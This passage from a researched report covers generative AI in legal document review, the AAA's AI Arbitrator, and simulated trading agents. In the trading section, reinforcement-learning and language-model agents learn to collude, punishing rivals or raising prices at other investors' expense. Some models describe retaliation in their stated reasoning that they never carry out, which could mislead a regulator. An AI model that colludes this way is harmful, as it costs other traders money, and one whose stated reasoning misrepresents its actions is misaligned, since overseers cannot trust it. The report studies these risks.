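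A model can outperform the reviewers who train it when their mistakes are random, because random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples. A misunderstanding that all the reviewers share would not cancel out. Cormack and Grossman have an interest in their own method, just as Relativity, which published Keeling's summary on its website, has an interest in aiR. Redgrave gave Cormack and Grossman its data, which let them test its conclusions. Few outsiders can test a commercial ranking system this way.

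### The expert's second look

After the blind review, the researchers tested the expert's decisions by showing him 151 documents that he had marked not responsive and aiR had marked responsive, this time with aiR's reasons and citations. He changed 10 to responsive and, according to Cameron, moved another 6 to borderline. He kept his original answer on the other 135.

If all ten changes were right, the sample contained at least 83 responsive documents. On his first reading, the expert had found 73 of them, or 88 per cent, which happens to equal aiR's published recall. With 83 as the total, aiR still has higher recall than the human team. It found 74, or 89 per cent, while the human team found between 47 and 57, or 57 to 69 per cent, depending on how many of the ten it had selected.

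But the second look could only help aiR. The expert did not reread the documents that he had marked responsive and aiR had rejected, where he might have changed his answer from responsive to not responsive. Nor did he reread the documents that both had rejected, which could include responsive ones. No second expert judged whether aiR's reasons were correct or merely persuasive. Keeling takes the changes as evidence that aiR can direct an expert's attention to documents worth another look. Cameron sees a risk of automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's answer less carefully than one should. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Cameron proposes repeating it in both directions, with an independent expert to judge the disputed documents.

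Reviewers often disagree with each other, and with their own earlier judgments, about whether a document is responsive. In earlier research that Cormack and Grossman cite, pairs of professional reviewers had overlaps of only 0.16 to 0.35. When one state archivist judged the same documents twice, the overlaps were 0.60 to 0.81. As with triage levels, there is no perfect record for measuring the software's accuracy.

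### From Da Silva Moore to Schulte

US courts first accepted the older kind of TAR in 2012, when Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck held in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* that lawyers could use it in suitable cases with large volumes of documents. They had to follow a reasonable process with quality control and keep the effort in proportion to the case. Researchers had by then tested such methods in blind, independent trials, so Peck had public evidence to draw on. Cameron, in *Legalweek’s GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, objects that lawyers have adopted generative review without equivalent testing.

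The first federal decision to accept generative AI for document review came in the summer of 2026, according to *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* by Peck (2026), a former judge. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, paying LinkedIn subscribers accuse the company of monopolising professional social networking and overcharging them. LinkedIn told them in May that it would run 25 keyword searches on employees' files and then use aiR on the results. The searches left 204,444 documents. When the subscribers asked for more detail, LinkedIn said that aiR would make the final decisions on responsiveness and that people would check samples from each category.

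The subscribers did not object to letting aiR decide, but they asked the court to stop LinkedIn from using keywords first and to make the company run aiR on the complete files of all 19 employees concerned and disclose how well it had performed. Favro's *“Search, Forward” with AI* lists the information they sought in their letter to the court, including recall, precision and elusion with 95 per cent confidence intervals, and whether the people checking aiR had seen its answers first.

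Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests in an order signed on 30 June. She treated aiR as a form of TAR under the parties' existing order on handling electronic documents. That order required LinkedIn only to disclose that it would use TAR to filter out documents, which LinkedIn had done. The subscribers' request for performance figures was "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side had searched rather than into the facts of the dispute. Courts disfavour such inquiries unless the requesting party can show a specific deficiency in what it received. Beeler held that the number of documents in the review did not by itself show a deficiency.

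The subscribers had not shown that any of the 25 keyword searches was too narrow. Two employees' files came to about 800 gigabytes, and Beeler found that processing everyone's files would impose a substantial burden. She told the parties to discuss the searches and allowed the subscribers to return to court if the two sides could not agree on changes.

ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* notes that the order does not bind other courts. Beeler also did not rule on whether a language model may make the final decision, because nobody had challenged it. The decision therefore gives more guidance on what an opponent can demand to know than on how accurate generative review must be.

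### What the other side can find out

Supporters of the rule argue that a party knows its own files best. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) presents *Schulte* as an application of this settled idea, which leads courts to let the producing party choose its search method unless there is concrete evidence of failure. On cost, Holland & Knight (2026) argue that companies use AI to make discovery cheaper, and that opponents should not use the savings to justify demanding a wider search. Lawyers also worry about revealing their thinking, because detailed instructions to a model can show how they understand the case.

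Disclosing performance figures is much less likely to reveal legal thinking than disclosing instructions. An opponent can't infer a lawyer's strategy from a recall of 88 per cent. Ahmadia and colleagues, who include a senior director at Relativity, strongly defend the confidentiality of instructions but consider a summary of the checking method and its results suitable for disclosure. The argument from cost is stronger. Once a party discloses a recall figure, its opponent can dispute the sample, the expert and whether the figure is high enough, and a court could face these disputes in every large case.

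The main objection is that the rule requires evidence that the requesting party cannot easily obtain. Only the producing party has the discarded documents, so only it can measure elusion. The requesting party must show a specific gap before it can see the figures that would reveal one. ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) asks how the requesting party would then know whether the AI had worked. That party can still look for replies to emails that are missing from the production, or compare the production with documents from other sources. These methods work best for documents that leave traces elsewhere, and would probably not reveal a set of Falcon emails that stayed inside one department.

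Keyword searches before the AI review make the problem harder to see. Suppose LinkedIn's searches caught 80 per cent of the responsive documents and aiR then found 88 per cent of those. Total recall would be 0.80 × 0.88, or about 70 per cent, but a check on the 204,444 documents alone would show 88 per cent. The 80 per cent is hypothetical, and nobody outside LinkedIn can calculate the real figure.

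Courts in the same federal district have let opponents see more in other cases. Berman and colleagues report that on 2 July 2026, in *FTC v. Uber*, a court ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked not responsive. An opponent can use such a sample to look for mistakes in the lawyers' coding. Such an order would not have helped in *Schulte*, where there were no training documents. The nearest equivalent would be the instructions, and courts have not settled whether a party must disclose them.

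In *James v. Cerebras*, the parties agreed to much fuller disclosure, and a judge approved their terms on 7 July. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), each side must disclose its instructions to the AI, report any change within three business days and test a random sample of the discarded documents. The parties expect elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, to be at most 3 per cent. Because both sides agreed to these terms, the case doesn't show that a court would impose them on an unwilling party.

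A review can also meet the 3 per cent limit while missing a large share of the responsive documents. In the Redgrave study, human reviewers discarded 880 of the sampled documents, 26 of which were responsive. This gave an elusion rate of 2.95 per cent, just within the limit, even though the reviewers had missed more than a third of the responsive documents. The recall figure that the LinkedIn subscribers requested would have shown such a failure if the sample also included documents that human reviewers had rejected.

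## An AI arbitrator trained on past awards

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit founded in 1926, has built an AI system that drafts arbitration decisions. In arbitration, the two sides of a dispute agree to let a neutral person settle it privately, and courts will normally enforce that person's decision, known as an award. The AAA opened its AI Arbitrator on 3 November 2025, according to its *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The service began with two-party construction disputes that need no hearing. A typical case might be a subcontractor's claim for $20,000 of extra work that the main contractor refuses to pay for.

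In the American Arbitration Association's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, Bridget McCormack, who led the AAA at the time, called the name "AI Arbitrator" shorthand for "a series of agents". The AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page states that the tool is not an autonomous agent, because a human arbitrator decides every case. Both descriptions are defensible, since the system works through many steps and takes at least one consequential action, choosing the human arbitrator who will review its draft, but can't issue an award.

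### From filing to signature

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant pays $2,500 and uploads the contract and an outline of the claim. If the respondent agrees to the process, each side files its arguments and evidence in turn. The AI system summarises each submission, and the party that filed it checks the summary. The system selects a human arbitrator from the association's national roster.

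Next, the system writes a summary of the whole case, and both parties comment on it. The human arbitrator reads the summary and comments and confirms the structure of the legal analysis (National Law Review, *The AI Arbitrator Is Here*, 2026). The system then analyses the main issues and drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it.

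| Step | Business days allowed |
|---|---|
| Respondent agrees and answers | 10 |
| Claimant's submission | 10 |
| Respondent's submission | 10 |
| Claimant's reply | 10 |
| Both parties comment on the summaries | Not fixed in the rules |
| Draft, human review and signature | 5 |

The parties never see the system's analysis of the issues or its draft award. Once the arbitrator has signed the award, they can request corrections only for clerical, typing or calculation errors.

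The AAA's page puts the savings at 20 to 25 per cent of the time and 35 to 45 per cent of the cost. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) also uses the AAA's figures but reports a larger time saving, from 60–75 days to 30–45. But the fixed steps in the table add up to 45 business days, or nine weeks. Software cannot make parties file early, and they would have to file well before their deadlines to finish in 45 calendar days.

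### Training data and cases so far

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) trained its AI arbitrator on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to its *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). It developed the system with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm. The underlying models come from OpenAI, according to Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*.

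"Trained" could mean that the American Arbitration Association (AAA) used the awards to adjust a model's parameters, or that it used them to write and test the system's instructions. The AAA's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* also mentions retrieval, in which software looks up relevant texts and adds them to the prompt. If the AAA found that an old award was wrong, it could delete the award from a retrieval library in minutes, but removing its influence from a model's parameters would be much harder.

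The system had produced no awards by March 2026, four months after it opened, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The law firm attributes this partly to the need for both parties to agree. Once a dispute has begun, a contractor who expects to lose has little reason to choose a faster process. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) gives no later count of cases or awards on its page. The page advertises a time saving of 20 to 25 per cent, but that figure dates from before the launch. The AAA's October 2025 fact sheet, *Understanding the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025), gave the same figure and credited it to early testing.

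In May 2026 the service accepted construction claims of up to $25,000, and the National Law Review named payer-provider disputes (between health insurers and the hospitals or doctors who bill them) as the next planned area. The AAA has instead announced an expansion into commercial cases, and its page mentions no launch for insurance or payer-provider disputes. The training data it described in 2025 consisted of construction awards, which would teach a model little about other commercial cases, such as disputes over software licences.

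### What past awards can teach

Past awards show which issues a decision should cover, how arbitrators read common contract clauses and how they calculate losses from delay. A system trained on 1,500 awards draws on more than most arbitrators will write in a career. It could also decide similar cases more consistently than a roster of individual arbitrators would, and Quinn Emanuel lists this predictability as an advantage.

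An arbitrator's award may be wrong, though. Court judgments can be wrong too, but appeal courts reverse some of them, and the reversals go on record. US courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning, David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg. If an arbitrator misread a payment clause ten years ago, the award probably looks the same in the AAA's files as a correct one. The experts who labelled examples may have caught some of these errors. The AAA also says it will benchmark draft awards against expert human judgement, but a system can do well on that test while repeating a mistake that most experts make.

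Past awards also leave out disputes that the parties settled, which is another case of selective labels. Suppose 100 subcontractors claim payment for extra work. Sixty of the claims are clearly sound, and the other 40 could go either way. The contractors settle 50 of the sound claims, so 50 disputes reach an arbitrator. The subcontractors win the 10 remaining sound claims and half of the 40 doubtful ones, so the awards show them winning 30 out of 50, or 60 per cent. If all 100 disputes had gone to an arbitrator, they would have won 80 per cent.

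This gap does little harm in the AI Arbitrator's own cases as long as it keeps receiving the same kinds of dispute. It matters more for the Resolution Simulator, a companion tool that the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced in March. The simulator gives one party a non-binding, simulated decision. The party can use it before filing a case, when the sound claims have not yet settled. A model that had learned the 60 per cent figure could make an average subcontractor's claim look weaker than it is. The error would be worst where there are few documents, because a model that reads the documents well should recognise most sound claims. If the subcontractor then accepts a low offer, there will be no award to check the estimate against.

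Small claims raise a different problem, because a party may lose for lack of a good argument. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Faster. Better. Smarter*, smaller companies and people without lawyers account for nearly 40 per cent of the association's commercial and construction cases. Suppose a contract requires written notice of extra work. A site manager tells a subcontractor not to bother with the paperwork, and the company then refuses to pay because it received no notice. A lawyer would argue that the company had waived the requirement. A subcontractor without a lawyer may not know to say so, and the award will record only that there was no notice and the claim failed. A model trained on enough awards like this could learn to give missing notice too much weight, even in a later case where the subcontractor does argue waiver.

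The AI Arbitrator's rules could add more such awards to the record, because they limit both the system and the human arbitrator to the positions, arguments and evidence in the parties' submissions. The limit protects each side from arguments it had no chance to answer, but an arbitrator who spots the missing waiver argument may have to leave it out.

### Parties who appear often

A large contractor may arbitrate dozens of disputes a year, while a small subcontractor may face only one in a decade. Critics of arbitration suspect it favours the frequent party. Bloomberg reports that lawyers who represent workers see employment arbitration as structurally tilted towards employers. This is one side's opinion, not a measure of how similar cases turn out, and it doesn't concern construction. It is still relevant to the AI Arbitrator because the AAA expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment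 disputes.

Win rates alone can't answer the question. Suppose the contractors in the example above are all experienced and therefore settled most of the claims they were bound to lose. They won 20 of the 50 disputes that reached an arbitrator, or 40 per cent. Another 100 subcontractors bring the same mix of claims against contractors who are new to arbitration and settle none of them. The new contractors win 20 of the 100 disputes, or 20 per cent. The experienced contractors' win rate is twice as high, although the arbitrators treated both groups identically.

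A model trained on these awards could turn that difference into a bias, even if the human arbitrators were fair. It might learn that contractors with a certain standard contract and well-kept records tend to win, and favour them in close cases. If the arbitrators had favoured frequent parties, the model could learn that too. Removing company names from the awards would only partly help, because the standard contract would remain. A paired test that swapped the names would also miss any bias based on the contract.

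The AAA's procedure weakens one possible cause of favouritism because the software chooses the arbitrator. Where parties help choose, an arbitrator who wants more work has a reason to please the companies likely to return. But a party may object to the arbitrator on grounds such as bias, and under the rules the AAA will then remove that person and the software will choose a replacement. A company with many cases could learn which arbitrators to object to. The AAA also has a reason to keep large companies content, since their standard contracts can send it a steady supply of cases.

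### One institution in several roles

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) holds the past awards, built the system with its partners, administers each case and keeps the roster from which the software picks the reviewer. It alone may interpret the rules, and it also checks its own product. Its *AI Arbitrator* video on guardrails describes evaluations for reliability and potential bias, but the video's summary gives no results. Aceris Law, a law firm, observes that assurances about the system's fairness rest largely on confidence in the AAA rather than on independent scrutiny.

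Outsiders would struggle to provide that scrutiny because the AAA keeps awards confidential. Researchers can't collect the training data, and competitors can't easily use it to build a rival system. The AAA could allow an outside test, as Redgrave did in document review. Independent arbitrators would decide a random sample of cases without seeing the drafts, and the AAA would publish how often they disagreed with the system.

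In a proposed class action, consumers have accused the AAA of monopolising consumer arbitration. The AAA has asked a federal court in Arizona to dismiss the case, arguing that the consumers are trying to hold it liable for contracts it never entered into, according to Law360's *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly Suit Tossed*.

The AAA's first answer to concerns about its power is that the tool is voluntary. "No one can force you to do it," an AAA official said at a webinar that Mayer Brown (2025) describes. If the respondent refuses, the claimant gets the fee back. The dispute then goes to the AAA's ordinary process if the parties had already agreed to arbitrate there. The right to refuse protects two companies of similar strength well but a small subcontractor less, because, as Quinn Emanuel notes, parties can also agree to the tool before any dispute arises. A main contractor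 could write it into every subcontract, and a firm that needs the work might sign.

The second safeguard is the human arbitrator, who, according to the fact sheet, is responsible for finding and correcting the system's errors. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the parties consented to an arbitrator "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" the AI's preliminary decision. The February 2026 version strengthens this wording by adding "revising as needed".

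This safeguard depends on arbitrators reading carefully, which costs money. The $2,500 fee covers both the AAA's charges and the arbitrator's pay. At a hypothetical rate of $400 an hour, it would buy about six hours of an arbitrator's time even if the AAA kept nothing. An arbitrator who reread every exhibit and redid the legal analysis would use up much of the saving. But a full arbitration might cost more than a $20,000 claim is worth, so the subcontractor's real alternative may be to drop the claim.

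Visible reasoning is the third safeguard. Quinn Emanuel suggests that the process may be more transparent than ordinary arbitration, because the parties can correct a summary of the case before anyone decides it. They should be able to catch a misread invoice or a missed argument this way, but not faulty legal analysis, which comes later and isn't shown to them. They also can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged.

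If an award is wrong, the parties have little recourse against those who produced it. By using the rules, they agree that neither the AAA nor the arbitrator is liable for any act or omission connected to the arbitration. Arbitrators commonly have such immunity because they could hardly work if every losing party could sue them. The clause also appears to protect the AAA as the developer of the software.

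### Whether courts will enforce the awards

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 lets US courts cancel an award only on narrow grounds, such as an arbitrator's bias, misconduct or use of powers the parties never gave. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg that enforcement would be questionable if no human signed off on the award. In the AAA's process, a human signs the award and the parties consent in writing to an AI draft, so the award is easier to defend in court. No court had ruled on an award from this kind of AI-assisted process by May 2026, according to the National Law Review.

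In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer alleged that an AAA arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide a dispute in 2024, before the AI Arbitrator existed. A federal court in California dismissed the challenge in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without considering whether the arbitrator had handed the decision over to ChatGPT.

A Canadian court cancelled an award in April 2026. In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, a sole arbitrator had relied on an AI tool that invented every legal citation in the award, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). The firm reads the judgment as allowing AI to assist an arbitrator but not to drive the decision. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* reads it more narrowly, as a ruling against relying on sources that don't exist. The narrower reading would largely leave the AAA's process unaffected. Under the broader one, a court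 might ask how much an arbitrator who began from a complete draft had decided. The parties in Quebec, however, had not agreed to the AAA's rules.

US law may be more forgiving. Horton doubts that an invented citation alone would overturn an award there. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill to bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, but Horton told Bloomberg that a categorical ban could conflict with the federal act. Enforcement abroad is less certain and usually depends on the New York Convention, a treaty under which countries enforce each other's awards. The National Law Review advises parties to cross-border disputes to weigh the risk before opting in, particularly where a country has strict due process requirements. The AAA plans to take on such disputes in a later phase.

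Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without an obvious sign such as an invented case. For the AI Arbitrator, the best evidence would come from comparing the draft with the signed award. But the parties don't receive the draft, and the rules bar them from calling the arbitrator or AAA staff to testify. A subcontractor who suspected the arbitrator had signed without reading would therefore find it very hard to prove.

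## Trading agents that learn to collude without being told to

Traders collude when they avoid competing with each other so that they all earn more at other investors' expense. Competition law targets agreements between people, but *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated trading agents that could not communicate and were not told to cooperate. The agents still earned more than competing traders would. Unlike a triage model trained on nurses' ratings, they learned from the results of their own trades, so their data had gaps where they had stopped making certain trades.

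The agents used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and gradually favours those that earn the most reward. Real markets already use the method to some extent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has approved a Nasdaq order type based on it, and has warned that trading algorithms could learn to coordinate by themselves.

### The simulated market

The simulation extends Albert Kyle's 1985 model, a standard account of trading on private information. In each period, traders deal in a new asset that expires at the end of the period, like an option on its last day. Two AI agents know exactly what the asset will be worth, v. Noise traders buy or sell at random. Information-insensitive investors ignore news about the asset. They buy when its price p is below the long-run average value v̄ and sell when it is above.

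A market maker sees the combined orders of the agents and noise traders, y, but not who placed them. It sets a price that keeps its own holdings small and is close to its best estimate of v. The price follows the rule

p = v̄ + λy,

where λ is the amount by which each unit ordered moves the price. An agent that orders x units earns (v − p)x. If the asset is worth more than average, the agent wants to buy, but each unit it buys raises the price that both agents pay.

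Suppose the asset is worth $24 more than average, each unit ordered raises the price by $1, and the noise traders happen to place no orders.

| | Units ordered | Rise in price | Profit of agent A | Profit of agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 8 and 8 | $16 | $64 | $64 |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 6 and 6 | $12 | $72 | $72 |
| Agent A cheats on the cartel | 9 and 6 | $15 | $81 | $54 |

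When both order 8 units, neither can gain by changing its order alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Both earn more if each orders 6, but then either can gain by ordering more, so a cartel needs something that stops its members from cheating. Collusion also makes the price less accurate. An accurate price would rise by $24, but it rises by $16 under competition and only $12 under the cartel.

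Dou and colleagues place the agents' profits on a scale from competition to a full cartel:

Δ = (πᶜ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ).

Here πᶜ is the average profit the agents made, πᴺ is the profit under competition and πᴹ is the profit of a full cartel. If each agent in the example earned $70, Δ would be (70 − 64) / (72 − 64), or 0.75. A high Δ can reflect a small gain in profit, because a full cartel in this example earns only 12.5 per cent more than competing traders.

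### How each agent learns

The agents use Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. Each agent keeps a table with a row for every situation, or state, and a column for each of 15 order sizes. A state s consists of the last period's price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. The cell Q(s, x) holds the agent's estimate of its total profit, now and later, if it orders x in state s and makes the best choices it knows of afterwards. After each trade, the agent updates one cell:

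new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × max Q(s′, x′)].

Here, π is the profit just earned, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, x′) is the highest estimate in the row for s′ across all possible next orders x′. The discount factor ρ, set at 0.95, makes later profits count slightly less than immediate ones. The forgetting rate α, set at 0.01 in the main runs, determines how much weight the newest result gets relative to everything learned before. The other cells in the table don't change.

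At first, an agent mostly picks orders at random. The share of random picks then shrinks towards zero, and the agent increasingly picks the order with the highest estimate. An agent tries each order size about 1.3 million times through random picks alone. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each set of conditions, continuing each one until no agent had changed its strategy for a million periods in a row.

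### Punishing a rival that trades too hard

When noise trading was low and insensitive investors were numerous, the agents in nearly all the simulations ended up using what economists call a price-trigger strategy. They placed small orders while the price stayed near its expected level, and large orders after a big price move. With so little noise trading, a big move usually meant that one of the agents had placed a large order.

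Dou and colleagues explain how the agents learn to collude. While both agents trade at random, large orders do best on average, so each learns to place them in every state. As the agents make fewer random choices, both end up placing large orders all the time. Prices move a lot, profits are low, and the agents' tables record poor results after big price moves. Because a large order after a calm period causes a big move, its estimated value also falls, eventually below that of a small order, and the agents switch to small orders in calm periods. They still place large orders after a big move, which works as a punishment even though neither agent has any concept of a rival or of cheating.

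To test this, the researchers forced one agent to trade harder for a single period. It earned more and its rival earned less. In the next period both traded hard, and both earned less than usual. Shocks to the price produced the same pattern. A tiny shock caused no response on average, while medium and very large shocks caused responses of similar size, as they would if crossing a threshold triggered the response. The best evidence is that Δ fell from about 0.75 to zero when the researchers deleted the last price from the agents' state, which left them unable to notice a big move. Before that, the agents earned about 10 per cent more than competing traders would.

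Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had already found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that Q-learning programs setting shop-style prices learn to punish a rival's price cut and then gradually return to cooperation. This is harder in trading because an agent can't see its rival's order and has to infer it from a price that noise traders also move.

### Giving up on large orders after bad luck

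When noise trading was high, the agents did not respond to each other, but their profits were well above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues attribute this to a fault in learning they call over-pruning.

Leaving aside future profits, suppose that α is 0.1 and that an agent correctly values a large order at 100 and a small one at 98. It places the large order, but noise traders happen to buy at the same moment, the price jumps and the agent loses 20. Its new estimate for the large order is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−20), or 88. The agent now prefers the small order, and because it updates only the cell for the order it places, the estimate of 88 stays in the table.

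Good luck has no such lasting effect. If the large order had earned 220, its estimate would have risen to 112. The agent would have kept placing large orders, and ordinary results would have brought the estimate back to about 100. After bad luck, the agent creates its own selective labels because it stops placing the orders whose results would correct its estimate. This affects large orders most because a random price move can cost more when an agent holds more units. At the lower forgetting rate in the main runs, it usually takes a run of bad luck to cause the same error.

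Forcing one agent to trade harder for a period again raised its profit and hurt its rival. This time the rival did not react, and the first agent immediately went back to small orders. It could have earned more by continuing, but one good result was not enough to correct its table.

| Noise trading | Insensitive investors | What keeps orders small |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Many | Punishment |
| High | Many | Over-pruning |
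| Low or high | Few | Over-pruning |

The number of insensitive investors matters because they absorb the agents' orders. Without them, the market maker tries harder to infer the asset's value from the order flow, and the agents must trade cautiously to avoid revealing it. Noise then dominates the price even if noise traders trade fairly little, so an agent can infer little from the price about what a rival did.

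More noise weakens punishment and strengthens over-pruning, so profits are highest when noise is either very low or very high. In one low-noise setting, the two agents earned about 54 each, almost all of it from insensitive investors. In a high-noise setting they earned the same, but 88 of their combined profit came from insensitive investors and 20 from noise traders. Those investors would have lost most of this money even if the traders had competed instead of colluding, so the harm from collusion is about a tenth of the agents' profit.

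Both kinds of collusion make the market work worse for everyone else. The agents' orders carry less information relative to the noise, and the average price is further from the asset's value. Liquidity also falls, meaning that a random order of a given size leaves the market maker with a larger unwanted position. Adding more agents made prices more accurate in both settings, but the effect on profits is less clear. With low noise, Δ fell once there were at least four agents. With high noise, the paper reports that Δ rose and calls this consistent with a proposition, although that proposition predicts a fall.

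### Is it collusion, and could it happen in a real market?

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) argues that "collusion" is the wrong word because it means a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. They define collusion by behaviour, as profits above the competitive level in a situation where an agent could gain for a while by trading more aggressively at others' expense. Over-pruned agents meet this definition, but only their own mistakes sustain the supposed cartel. A regulator would need different remedies for agents that punish their rivals and agents that ignore them. Hiding the information that agents use to monitor each other could stop the punishment, but it wouldn't change the behaviour of agents that already ignore their rivals.

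Hao Yang, an economist at the Swiss Finance Institute who discussed the paper at an IESE workshop, asks whether anyone would train a trading program for so long. The paper's simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade a second during US market hours, even 20 million periods would take more than three years. A firm could train its agent in a simulator, but Yang points out that there may not be enough data to train on. Real market conditions also change, whereas the paper's simulated market keeps the same basic rules over those 20 million periods.

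Newer algorithms may learn to collude faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) finds that one such algorithm can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about two trading days at one trade a second. In 36 per cent of simulations, the agents learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. But the simulations used a pricing game with predictable demand, which lacks the noise that makes punishment difficult in trading.

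Over-pruning is also a weakness of crude learning algorithms. Dou and colleagues find that it largely disappears when the forgetting rate is very close to zero, and that an agent with a lower rate can profit at the expense of one with a higher rate. A trading firm therefore has a reason to buy better software. They add that if every firm did so, all of them would earn less. When allowed to choose their own forgetting rates, the agents settled together on high ones. Human managers, however, may be less patient with an agent that keeps missing profits.

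### Tests with language-model traders

Many newer trading agents use a language model that reads a description of the market and replies with an order. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested both kinds of agent. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to trade more aggressively for one period, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Both versions used the same random draws, so any systematic difference came from the forced trade.

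Their Q-learning traders reproduced over-pruning. The traders' order sizes were 86 per cent of the way from competitive to cartel levels, yet the rival never reacted to cheating, which was profitable. The effect disappeared when the researchers also updated the estimates for orders the agent had not placed, which filled the gap in its data. When there was little noise, the rival did respond, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. The study is therefore stronger evidence for over-pruning than for punishment.

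No language-model trader punished a rival unless the prompt told it to. Models without step-by-step reasoning barely adjusted their orders to the size of the market, so the same pair could look very competitive in a small market and more restrained than a cartel in a large one. A small model trained by playing against copies of itself earned 15 per cent more than competing traders, about what a cartel would earn. It had learned to set its order size equal to the asset value stated in its prompt, and it did the same when it traded alone.

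In a separate pricing game, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did match a rival's price cut and wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Other models also wrote about retaliation but never carried it out, so a regulator who read only an agent's stated reasoning could be misled. Tran and Yu warn that their results don't show deployed agents are safe, because they used simplified markets and trained only small models.

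Language models can also miss the competitive price for reasons unrelated to their rivals, so a high price in a market where they trade is weak evidence of collusion. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a classic 1962 experiment in which people trading an unnamed good soon settled near the competitive price. By the fifth round, prices typically differed from that level by 3.5 per cent among the human traders and by 11.7 per cent among agents running GPT-5.4 mini. Two larger models showed no steady improvement. Agents running the full GPT-5.4 often changed their offers a cent at a time without ever closing the deal.

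Communication makes collusion easier. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), five language-model sellers faced five buyers. The sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other and less under regulatory oversight, but pressure from an authority figure to raise profits outweighed the risk of being caught. Collusion can be harder when the agents differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient pricing agents raised prices by 22 per cent, while a patient agent and a short-sighted one raised them by 10 per cent. Prices stayed near competitive levels when language models were paired with Q-learning agents. Markets may therefore be safer when firms buy different systems than when they share a supplier.

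### Backtests on prices the model has read about

Before a firm gives an agent money, it usually runs a backtest, which replays old prices and calculates what the agent would have earned. Price records are largely free of selective labels, but a language model's training text may include news stories and analyses that explain how those prices moved. A backtest on 2022 prices may therefore partly test the model's memory.

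In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any market data. Its answers had the right direction 75 per cent of the time, while always choosing the more common direction would have been right 53 per cent of the time. The rank correlation between its answers and the real moves was 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could be due to chance.

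Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events does not work well. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on these agents, describes a test in which a model given those instructions read company earnings calls from 2019 and still named COVID-19 as a risk. Hiding company names and dates helps only partly, since models can sometimes work them out from small clues. Researchers have also trained a separate model for each year, using only text published by then. One such model, ChronoGPT-Instruct, had a Sharpe ratio (return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility) of 0.95, against 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models. On those figures, more than half of the unrestricted models' apparent forecasting ability was real.

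*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares the performance of five published agent designs before and after October 2023, when the training data of their underlying model, GPT-4o, ended. It uses two half-year periods with similar market gains, 13.8 per cent in 2021 and 13.4 per cent in 2024. The agents' total returns were 50 to 72 per cent lower in the later period. The model's memory of the earlier period is a likely cause, because 69 to 82 per cent of the agents' predictions stayed the same when the researchers altered the news, prices or indicators they received. Some of the fall could have other causes, since two periods with the same overall return can still favour different stocks.

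A backtest can also let an agent trade on future news if it matches news to prices by date alone. If a company reports good results at 4.05 p.m., five minutes after the market closes, the agent appears to buy at the 4 p.m. price using news that had not yet been published. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a stock after good company news and bet against it after bad news. The rule made 0.32 per cent per trade when news was matched by date, but lost 0.07 per cent when the test used the true publication times and traded at the next morning's opening price.

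### Results after the training data ends

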